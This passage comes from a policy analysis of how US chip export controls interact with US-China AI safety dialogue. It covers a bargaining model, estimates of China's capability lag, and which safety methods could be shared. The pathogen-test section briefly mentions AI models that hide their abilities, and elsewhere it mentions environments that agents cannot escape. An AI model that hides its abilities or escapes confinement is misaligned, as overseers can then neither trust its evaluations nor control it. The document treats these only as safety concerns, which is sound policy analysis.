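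The leaders' rapport probably helped the talks survive the chip rule. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But it is hard to tell how much of the friendliness came from what each man hoped to get. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that its officials saw divisions inside the Trump administration behind the latest ones. On her account, Beijing was warm to Trump because he might restrain his own officials.

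Beijing had some reason to hope so. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is among the best-known opponents of strict chip controls.

China's weak demand for the H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, is evidence against the idea that it was cooperating to get chips. But it may have been hoping for better chips, or for fewer restrictions on renting them and on buying the equipment to make its own. It may also have wanted the controls to stop tightening, even if it didn't want more American chips.

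Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead also gave him more room to approve the talks. That lends some support to McGuire's argument, but Trump has also used the lead as a reason to avoid new guardrails.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. The truce gave the leaders occasions to talk, and the AI incidents gave them a new subject. Rapport and the hope of softer controls help explain why Beijing answered the November rule with a threat instead of a boycott. The order of events fits this account, but it would also fit one in which the hope of softer controls mattered much more. Chinese leaders do not publish their reasons, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

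### How much so few cases can show

AI chip controls were in force or about to take effect at every one of these meetings. No US-China meeting on frontier AI has taken place without them, so there is no comparison case, and the controls could have weakened every agreement undetected. Geneva might have led to a second round if Chinese officials had had nothing to protest. The meetings also affect the controls, since Trump held back restrictions before a visit. A summit may therefore have been quiet because he avoided a dispute, which would not show that the talks could have survived one.

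The Cold War involved a second pair of countries, but it is not an independent test of the same policy. Washington and Moscow reached their agreements over decades and after a crisis that could have killed millions of people, so it would be wrong to infer that the United States and China will limit AI while the controls remain. The Cold War agreements do show that a technology embargo does not by itself make such agreements impossible.

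Beijing may soon stop expecting softer controls, and its response would help show why relations thawed. Early in December 2026, Congress was preparing to add more chip measures to the annual defence bill. Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter enforcement after the new Congress meets in January, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. If shared fear of AI keeps China in the talks, it should continue preparing the incident channel even then, but it would have more reason to delay if it was mainly hoping for relief from the controls.

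Trump and Xi were due to meet again before that, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The truce runs out less than four weeks after the summit. If it lapses, anyone assessing how the chip controls affect the AI dialogue will have to separate their effect from that of a renewed trade war.

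## When a restricted country would hold out for chips

China may be discussing AI safety because it fears the technology, or because it hopes the talks will soften the chip controls. The same hope could lead it to refuse to cooperate, if it thought Washington would trade chips for its cooperation. A simple bargaining model shows when refusing would make sense. The model's numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

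- $s$ is the value to the restricted country of the lower risk that cooperation brings.
- $c$ is what taking part costs it, for example in lost speed or exposed secrets.
- $v$ is what looser controls would be worth to it.
- $p$ is the added chance that refusing wins looser controls.

The word "added" matters. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that the United States will loosen its controls even if China cooperates. Cooperating is then worth $s - c + qv$ to China, and refusing is worth $(q + p)v$. The term $qv$ appears on both sides and cancels, so China takes part if

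$$s - c > p \times v, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{s - c}{v}.$$

With $s = 10$, $c = 4$ and $v = 30$, cooperation is worth 6 on balance, and China takes part only if $p$ is below 0.2. If tighter controls raise $v$ to 60, the threshold falls to 0.1.

| Situation | $s$ | $c$ | $v$ | China takes part if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Tighter controls make chips scarcer | 10 | 4 | 60 | 0.10 |
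| A serious incident increases fear of AI | 16 | 4 | 30 | 0.40 |
| The talks cover only an incident channel | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0.30 |
| The talks cover pacing | 10 | 9 | 30 | 0.03 |

Tighter controls can make China more or less likely to take part. They raise $v$, but they lower $p$ if they convince Beijing that refusing won't help. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.25 and holding out is worth 7.5, so China refuses. If new controls double $v$ but cut $p$ to 0.05, the value of holding out falls to 3 and China takes part. If Beijing thinks the new controls are as negotiable as the old ones, $p$ stays at 0.25, holding out is worth 15, and China still refuses.

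The last two rows of the table change only the cost. In practice, $s$ would differ too, because pacing would probably reduce risk more than an incident channel would. The value of $p$ would also differ, because Washington would hardly revise its chip policy to get an incident channel but might do so to get pacing. China therefore has most reason to hold out over the most demanding forms of cooperation. If $c$ is greater than $s$, China refuses even when it has no hope of getting chips.

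The value of $p$ can also be negative. If Beijing believes that good relations lead to softer controls, it would expect refusing talks to reduce its chances of getting chips, and it might join talks that it considers worthless in themselves. Trading chips for commitments would create this incentive deliberately.

### What the model leaves out

Governments sometimes refuse things that would benefit them. Chinese leaders might stay away from talks out of resentment, or because meeting soon after a new chip rule would make them look weak at home. Prestige could instead draw them in, since a dialogue on AI would signal that China is the only other country that matters. The model also leaves out Chris McGuire's point about Beijing's distrust of arms control. One could add all of these factors to $s$ or $c$, but without a separate way to measure them, one could then make the model fit any decision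 after the fact.

In the model, taking part is also a yes-or-no choice by a single decision-maker. In practice, China could attend every meeting and say nothing useful, and the officials who decide on safety talks are different people from the engineers who are short of chips.

### The value and cost of cooperation

Chinese officials have become more open about their fear of American AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI could help hostile forces find and "weaponise" software flaws, citing Claude and GPT as examples, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). He also warned of deepfake "political rumours".

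This fear raises $s$ only where cooperation would reduce the danger. An incident channel helps with an American AI agent that enters a Chinese network by accident, but not with rumours or deliberate hacking by an American intelligence agency. Much of what Chen fears would therefore raise $s$ only if a broader agreement restrained how Americans use their models.

The controls add to $c$ because a warning about an incident may reveal where a Chinese company gets its chips. This may already be getting harder to hide. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. If the method is reliable, an incident warning reveals less than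 a company might fear, but the company also has a new reason to stop publishing its weights.

### Has Washington given China a reason to wait?

Trump has repeatedly changed his position on selling advanced chips to China. In August 2025 he suggested that Nvidia might sell China a weaker version of Blackwell. By November he said that only Americans should have the most advanced chips, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. A month later he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell.

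Trump suggested in a November 2026 Fox News interview that the US could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Within days he said he wanted to keep Blackwell out of China but would accept sales of older chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'*. The two remarks are compatible if a chip counts as older once Nvidia has replaced it.

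This record gives China reason to expect looser controls eventually, but not as a reward for refusing safety talks. Trump linked Blackwell sales to the arrival of better chips, not to anything China does. If the sales will happen on that schedule anyway, they belong in $q$, and holding out could at most make them happen sooner. China also can't count on the schedule, because most of that third year falls after Trump leaves office.

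The H200 decision is the best evidence of what changes American policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials worried that the bans were speeding up Chinese companies' development of their own chips, and seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Neither account mentions safety cooperation. This evidence suggests that the Chinese government would be more likely to get looser controls by supporting Huawei than by boycotting safety talks.

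For modest talks, $p$ may even be negative, since Trump has postponed chip limits ahead of a summit. Washington has not asked for pacing, so there is no comparable evidence about it.

Congress may soon limit what Trump can offer China. The defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, is set to include three chip bills, Eastland reports. They are the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would make American allies stop selling China chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times. The AI Overwatch Act models its review of chip sales on the one for major arms sales abroad, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), and the act's supporters want to keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

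A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a milder bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American buyers purchase AI chips before Chinese buyers. If the new bills pass, Beijing will see that presidential goodwill and company lobbying count for less than they did. That would lower $p$ if China was thinking of withholding cooperation to get chips, and only in that case would more credible controls help. If China was cooperating to keep Trump's goodwill, the laws would take away part of its reward for doing so.

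The Commerce Department will still decide, case by case, whether overseas data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies may continue after 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Beijing could reasonably try to influence those decisions.

Changes to the controls encourage China to hold out when they seem to follow Chinese pressure, but frequent changes do not by themselves have this effect. A sudden concession after China cancelled a meeting would encourage it to cancel more, even if the chips involved were modest. If the United States instead published a schedule for releasing chips as they aged, China would gain nothing by waiting for a better offer.

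### What more chips would be worth

Chinese developers have said openly that they are short of compute. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that "we are stretched thin" and that serving customers took most of the company's resources. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. By one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

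Chinese chips are an imperfect substitute. Developers who use them need two to four times as much computing power to train a model, an analyst says in Malay Mail's *As China’s ‘AI Tigers’ go public, analysts warn of mounting costs* (2026).

The November rule made the shortage worse, though some developers were hit harder than others. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". Moonshot depends heavily on chips rented abroad, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that capacity inside China could not replace them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has since looked for more compute in Europe. Other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones and are less exposed.

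These companies have reasons to stress their compute shortage, since it excuses slow progress and strengthens their case for state support. But Moonshot's search for compute is harder to dismiss as exaggeration, and the companies' statements are consistent enough to suggest that they would value looser controls highly.

The Chinese government seems to value American chips less. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not let them into mainland China. That is nearly 800 times the compute threshold at which the November rule requires a licence for overseas rentals. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In late 2025, Chinese regulators considered letting companies buy H200s only if they also bought domestic chips.

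Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency has had some success. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850 per cent in the first half of 2026. The profits show that the chips are selling, though even poor chips would sell in a protected market. Beijing may therefore put little value on the H200 and much more on chipmaking equipment or an end to new restrictions. If so, an American negotiator who judged $v$ by Moonshot's statements would offer the wrong thing.

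The value of American chips will also change over time. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects acute pressure on model training in the short term but says the restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, $v$ will fall. Both the temptation to hold out and Washington's bargaining position in any trade of chips for commitments would then be strongest in 2027.

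### How far behind are Chinese models?

The case for accepting these bargaining problems is that controls keep China behind in AI. Estimates of the gap differ because they compare different models on different tests.

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It has compared countries and, separately, open-weight models with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* also gives a figure for hacking skill, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI tested one Chinese model in five fields, including software and mathematics. The smallest figure comes from Stanford's annual AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

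| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
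| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Scores of the top American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |

The open-weight figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, not between Chinese and American ones. They leave out closed Chinese models and would include an American open-weight model if it were the best available. Epoch AI's comparison by country avoids this problem, but its data end before the events of 2026.

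Stanford's percentage measures a difference in test scores, not how long one country takes to catch up with another. When two models answer nearly every question on a test, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an earlier fall in the performance gap, from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, as evidence that technological leads do not last. But over the same years, the best Chinese model was never less than four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

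The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private results may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which can make them perform worse.

The estimates disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. CAISI reported a widening gap, while The Decoder cites an index by the company Artificial Analysis on which the gap stayed roughly constant. A single new model can also change the apparent gap for a few weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index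 in July and ninth by mid-September.

### Do the controls widen the gap?

None of these studies shows what the gap would have been without controls. Jin and colleagues, who come closest to studying China's response, found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. But they counted papers, patents and copies of software projects, so their results show that developers adapted, but not whether they caught up. Western researchers have also adopted some of DeepSeek's published techniques, so Chinese methods that save compute can help American developers too.

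The size of the compute shortage suggests that chips only partly explain how far Chinese models trail American ones. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If the lag depended on compute alone, a 16-fold shortage would put China between two and four years behind. This assumes that the compute needed to keep up grows by 2 to 3.5 times a year, the rate at which Woodward and Rogoyski say costs are growing. The calculation is crude because American companies spread their chips over many projects, but something else must be making up much of the difference. 80,000 Hours argues that this includes a lot of American help.

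If so, removing the help could widen the gap considerably. The November rule is the best test so far, but American companies were also getting better at blocking distillation at the time. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5. The Business Times' sources blame this partly on the safeguards against distillation. The rule can explain little of that delay because it took effect only on 19 November, but one source expects it to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

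Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas compute. If its models are seven months behind the frontier at release, the company would average ten months behind over a six-month release cycle and thirteen over a twelve-month cycle. That would be a real setback for Moonshot, but it is far short of the 18 to 24 months that McGuire thinks tighter controls could achieve. A gap of that size would require slower progress in each new model or delays at every leading Chinese developer.

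Kyle Chan's analysis for VOA gives a way to distinguish the effects of blocked distillation from those of limits on rented chips. He expects blocked distillation to slow the smaller updates between flagship models first, because developers use other models' answers in post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. Limits on rented chips should do more to delay flagships, which need large pretraining runs. The effects will overlap because post-training now uses a lot of compute too. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

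The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that controls have made frontier AI slower and more expensive to develop in China, but China's measured lag has mostly stayed between a few months and a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months, which is within the range Epoch AI has already recorded.

### Findings that would favour each view

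The plan to tighten controls first would work only if the gap grew well beyond a year, on private tests as well as public ones, and Beijing then became more willing to discuss limits. If the gap grew but China withdrew from the talks or rushed out its own models, the plan would have failed even though the controls had widened the gap.

They would also need Washington to decide that its lead was large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that when she asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, nobody could say clearly how big it should be. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A published figure, with a commitment to act on it, would be good evidence against that conclusion.

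The case for keeping safety talks separate from chip policy would be stronger if China's conduct in the talks did not vary with chip policy. One sign would be Chinese specialists answering technical questions as fully after a new restriction as before it. Attendance is weaker evidence, because a delegation can attend and offer nothing.

The strongest evidence for critics of the controls would be a Chinese frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, which Chan calls the "real benchmark". If such models stayed about six months behind American ones after the overseas rentals ended, the controls would be giving the United States little advantage. The critics would still have to show that easing the controls improved cooperation.

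An exchange makes sense only if Beijing wants something that Washington can safely sell. The H200s in Hong Kong are evidence that it doesn't, but a Chinese request for Blackwell chips or rented compute in return for a specific, checkable promise would suggest that it does. Beijing could also make such a request just to delay new controls. Its willingness to let inspectors see the chips would help show whether it meant to keep the promise.

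## Whether safety knowledge can be shared without strengthening a rival

Chip controls limit how many chips Chinese developers have, but not how much work they get out of each one. Suppose an American researcher tells a Chinese company about a training method that needs 20 per cent less computing. If the company has 10,000 chips, it could then do work that used to take 12,500. An American supplier would need a licence to sell it 2,500 more chips, but the researcher could explain the method in a conversation.

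Chinese developers would be quick to use a saving in compute. Jin and colleagues found that research in China shifted towards compute-saving methods after the 2022 controls. An American official who supports the controls therefore has reason to scrutinize any exchange of dual-use safety techniques, which make AI systems safer but can also make them more capable.

### How safety research can help a rival

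RAND describes three ways that sharing safety knowledge can strengthen a rival. The first is that some techniques directly serve both safety and a rival's other goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers that get better ratings. Raters can reward a model for refusing to help a poisoner, but also for being more useful to customers or, in RAND's example, for following Communist Party ideology.

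Developers can also repurpose safety tools. A test of hacking skill has a model attempt a series of break-ins and records which ones succeed. A developer who wants a model to hack better can train it on the same tasks, rewarding it for each success.

Finally, safety research can produce insights that later make AI cheaper. One of the main aims of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is to provide evidence that a model is safe to use. In a few cases, its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs for the basic building blocks of AI systems. RAND notes that these designs are no safer, but they help developers who have little hardware, such as Chinese companies under export controls.

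It is too late to protect some of this knowledge. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of RLHF in 2017, and Chinese developers already use the technique. American companies also publish much of their interpretability research, so Chinese engineers can read it whether or not the two countries hold safety talks. But evaluators keep many tests of dangerous skills private, partly so that developers can't train models on the questions.

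RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. By most estimates, China is four to eight months behind, so a few months would be a large part of the American lead. However, withholding one method for three months wouldn't delay a whole model by three months, because the developer could keep improving the model in other ways.

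A safety method could also increase the danger without making a model more capable. RAND compares such methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese commanders trusted AI more, they might use it in weapons, where a remaining fault could start a crisis. If a safeguard halved accidents per use but use tripled, accidents would rise by 50 per cent. This concern is serious for military systems but much less convincing for a safeguard that stops a public chatbot from helping a terrorist, since people already use chatbots widely.

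### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* At the time, it was also refusing to sell the Soviet Union advanced machine tools under the CoCom embargo.

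The early locks on nuclear warheads were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A lock also doesn't make a warhead more powerful, whereas RLHF can make a model both safer and more useful. The closest equivalents to these locks in AI are measures that confine a system or shut it down, such as a test environment that an agent can't escape.

Although RAND thinks circumstances tended to favour sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, the United States did not do so. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact with those countries, whereas American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before. American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall risk.

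This is why RAND wants American specialists to start meeting their Chinese counterparts now, even if at first they do little more than restate what they agree on. But three countries are not much evidence. The Soviet Union also had a far larger arsenal than China or Pakistan, so the United States had more to gain from locks on Soviet weapons.

American and Chinese AI researchers already have a good deal of contact. China became the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still was in 2022, according to data that Bucknall and colleagues cite. Most American papers in the field, however, had no foreign co-author. The two governments' specialists have had far fewer chances to meet.

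### Which areas of research are easier to share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse. They rate each risk for four areas of research:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
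|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much compute a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, such as tests of dangerous skills | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers or software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

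Protocols score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Countries can still try to shape a common standard to favor their own companies.

Verification usually means checking a specific claim, which reveals less than an open-ended search. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a government that helps to design a checking device could build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying people who find flaws.

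Evaluations are harder to share, partly because testers need techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks. A developer who learns a new technique of this kind gets a more capable model from the same chips. Tests for biological or cyber risks also contain specialist knowledge that could reach the rival.

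Shared infrastructure can conflict directly with the chip controls. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, but the same machines could train commercial or military models. The United States would be giving Chinese researchers some of the compute it is trying to withhold. Sharing testing software would be much less risky, and the British government already publishes its own.

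These ratings are judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area can rate as safe to share because there is little new to learn from it. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend avoiding the riskier areas, and some work within them carries less risk. For example, specialists could compare ways to make test results more reliable without discussing how to draw out more of a model's capabilities. That distinction matters for the official dialogue, which Scott Bessent expects to cover the testing of advanced models before release.

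### Three policies for sharing a pathogen test

Suppose the US government has a test that measures whether a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Biologists have written the questions and a marking guide, and the testers know how to get a model to show its full ability. The government also has rules on when companies must run the test and what they must do if a model fails. American officials have to decide how much of this to share with China.

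RAND leans towards sharing only non-technical practice. The Americans would explain their rules, including the "red line" at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, but not share the test for whether a model has crossed it. The two countries probably have enough common ground for this conversation. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the United States has since revoked the executive order that was central to their analysis.

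The weakness of this policy is that a rule works only if the test used to enforce it is rigorous. A Chinese developer could adopt the American red line, use an easy test, and honestly report that its model had passed. American officials would then know that China had a rule but couldn't tell whether it worked.

**Methods that improve safety much more than capability are worth sharing.** Sheehan gives the example of a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. If "25 per cent safer" means that a quarter of the remaining risk disappears, ten such methods used one after another would remove about 94 per cent of the risk and make the model about 22 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every four months, as Chris McGuire claims, that gain equals about five weeks of progress.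 Real methods would overlap, and nobody can measure safety or capability this precisely, but the calculation shows why a small gain in a rival's capability can be worth accepting for a large gain in safety.

However, an average can hide a gain in a dangerous skill. If a developer trained a model on the pathogen questions, its general ability might hardly change while it became much better at designing pathogens. Officials would therefore have to estimate the effect on that skill. Sheehan recognises that the difference between testing for a capability and learning how to build it can be small. If a technical exchange looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss their broader approaches to testing instead, which is close to RAND's policy.

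The Center for American Progress recommends open publication only for research on alignment and control. That would include a better way to train models to refuse requests for help with pathogens, but not the questions used to test the models, which are neither. Publishing the training method might make Chinese open-weight models safer, but the method would also reach people who want to get around the safeguard, and no one could take it back.

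Applied to the pathogen test, the three policies would probably lead to these choices:

| What the Americans could share | RAND | Sheehan | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for running the test and responding to a failure | Share | Share | Discuss in a working group |
| Training that makes a model refuse | Withhold | Share if it adds little capability | Publish |
| Ways to catch a model hiding its abilities | Withhold | Share if they add little capability | Publish if they count as control research |
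| Techniques for getting the most out of a model | Withhold | Probably withhold | Not covered |
| Questions and marking guide | Withhold | Withhold | Not covered |

The main reason to withhold the questions and marking guide is that they could help a terrorist, and every additional person who has them makes a leak more likely. This has little to do with China, which would have the same reason to protect its own test, so a refusal to share these details need not offend either side.

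In this example, the most useful policy would combine parts of all three. The United States could explain its rules, publish its refusal training, and privately discuss how to catch a model that hides its abilities. But Chinese developers would still lack the American test, which may be better than their own.

A Chinese company might be able to use an American safety test without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest evaluators can build secure environments that keep test data private. The company could run an unreleased model in such an environment and receive only a pass or a fail, which would give it less guidance than a detailed score. Both countries would have to trust the equipment, since the Americans would want to protect their questions and the company would want to protect its model. This arrangement is unnecessary for open-weight models,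 because American evaluators can test a downloaded copy and tell the developer privately if the model fails.

### What the United States could learn from China

The United States would also learn from sharing. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials expect safety talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Sheehan adds that the American lead in tests and safeguards may not last, because Chinese researchers have been inventive despite having less compute. If the next important safety method came from China, the United States would regret having made secrecy a habit.

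RAND thinks Americans have even more to learn from China about regulation than about technical safety, and gives incident reporting as an example. In January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government as of November 2026. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled. A White House accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to inform regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

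China's experience could help American officials design a reporting duty. They could ask which incidents Chinese companies actually report, how long they take, and whether regulators receive so many minor reports that they miss serious ones. This information isn't in the published regulations, but the officials who run the system may have it.

Once a government knows from model registration who the developers are and can require them to test their models, it can add a new duty without building a new system. Sheehan explains that China's early AI rules were meant to control what information AI spread online. Regulators later used the same tools for labelling AI-generated content and for rules on companion chatbots, and they are now developing safeguards for AI agents. In the United States, even a short register of frontier models, with an emergency contact for each developer, would help officials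 respond to a warning from Beijing about an American agent.

China is less useful as a guide to judging what companies report. Delo notes that China has no central body for AI safety and divides oversight among its internet regulator, several ministries and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical skills, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs. The United States has specialists at CAISI, but CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

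Chinese officials could describe how their reporting system works without revealing how their companies build models. They might be less willing to say how often companies fail to report incidents, which is one of the things American officials would most need to know.
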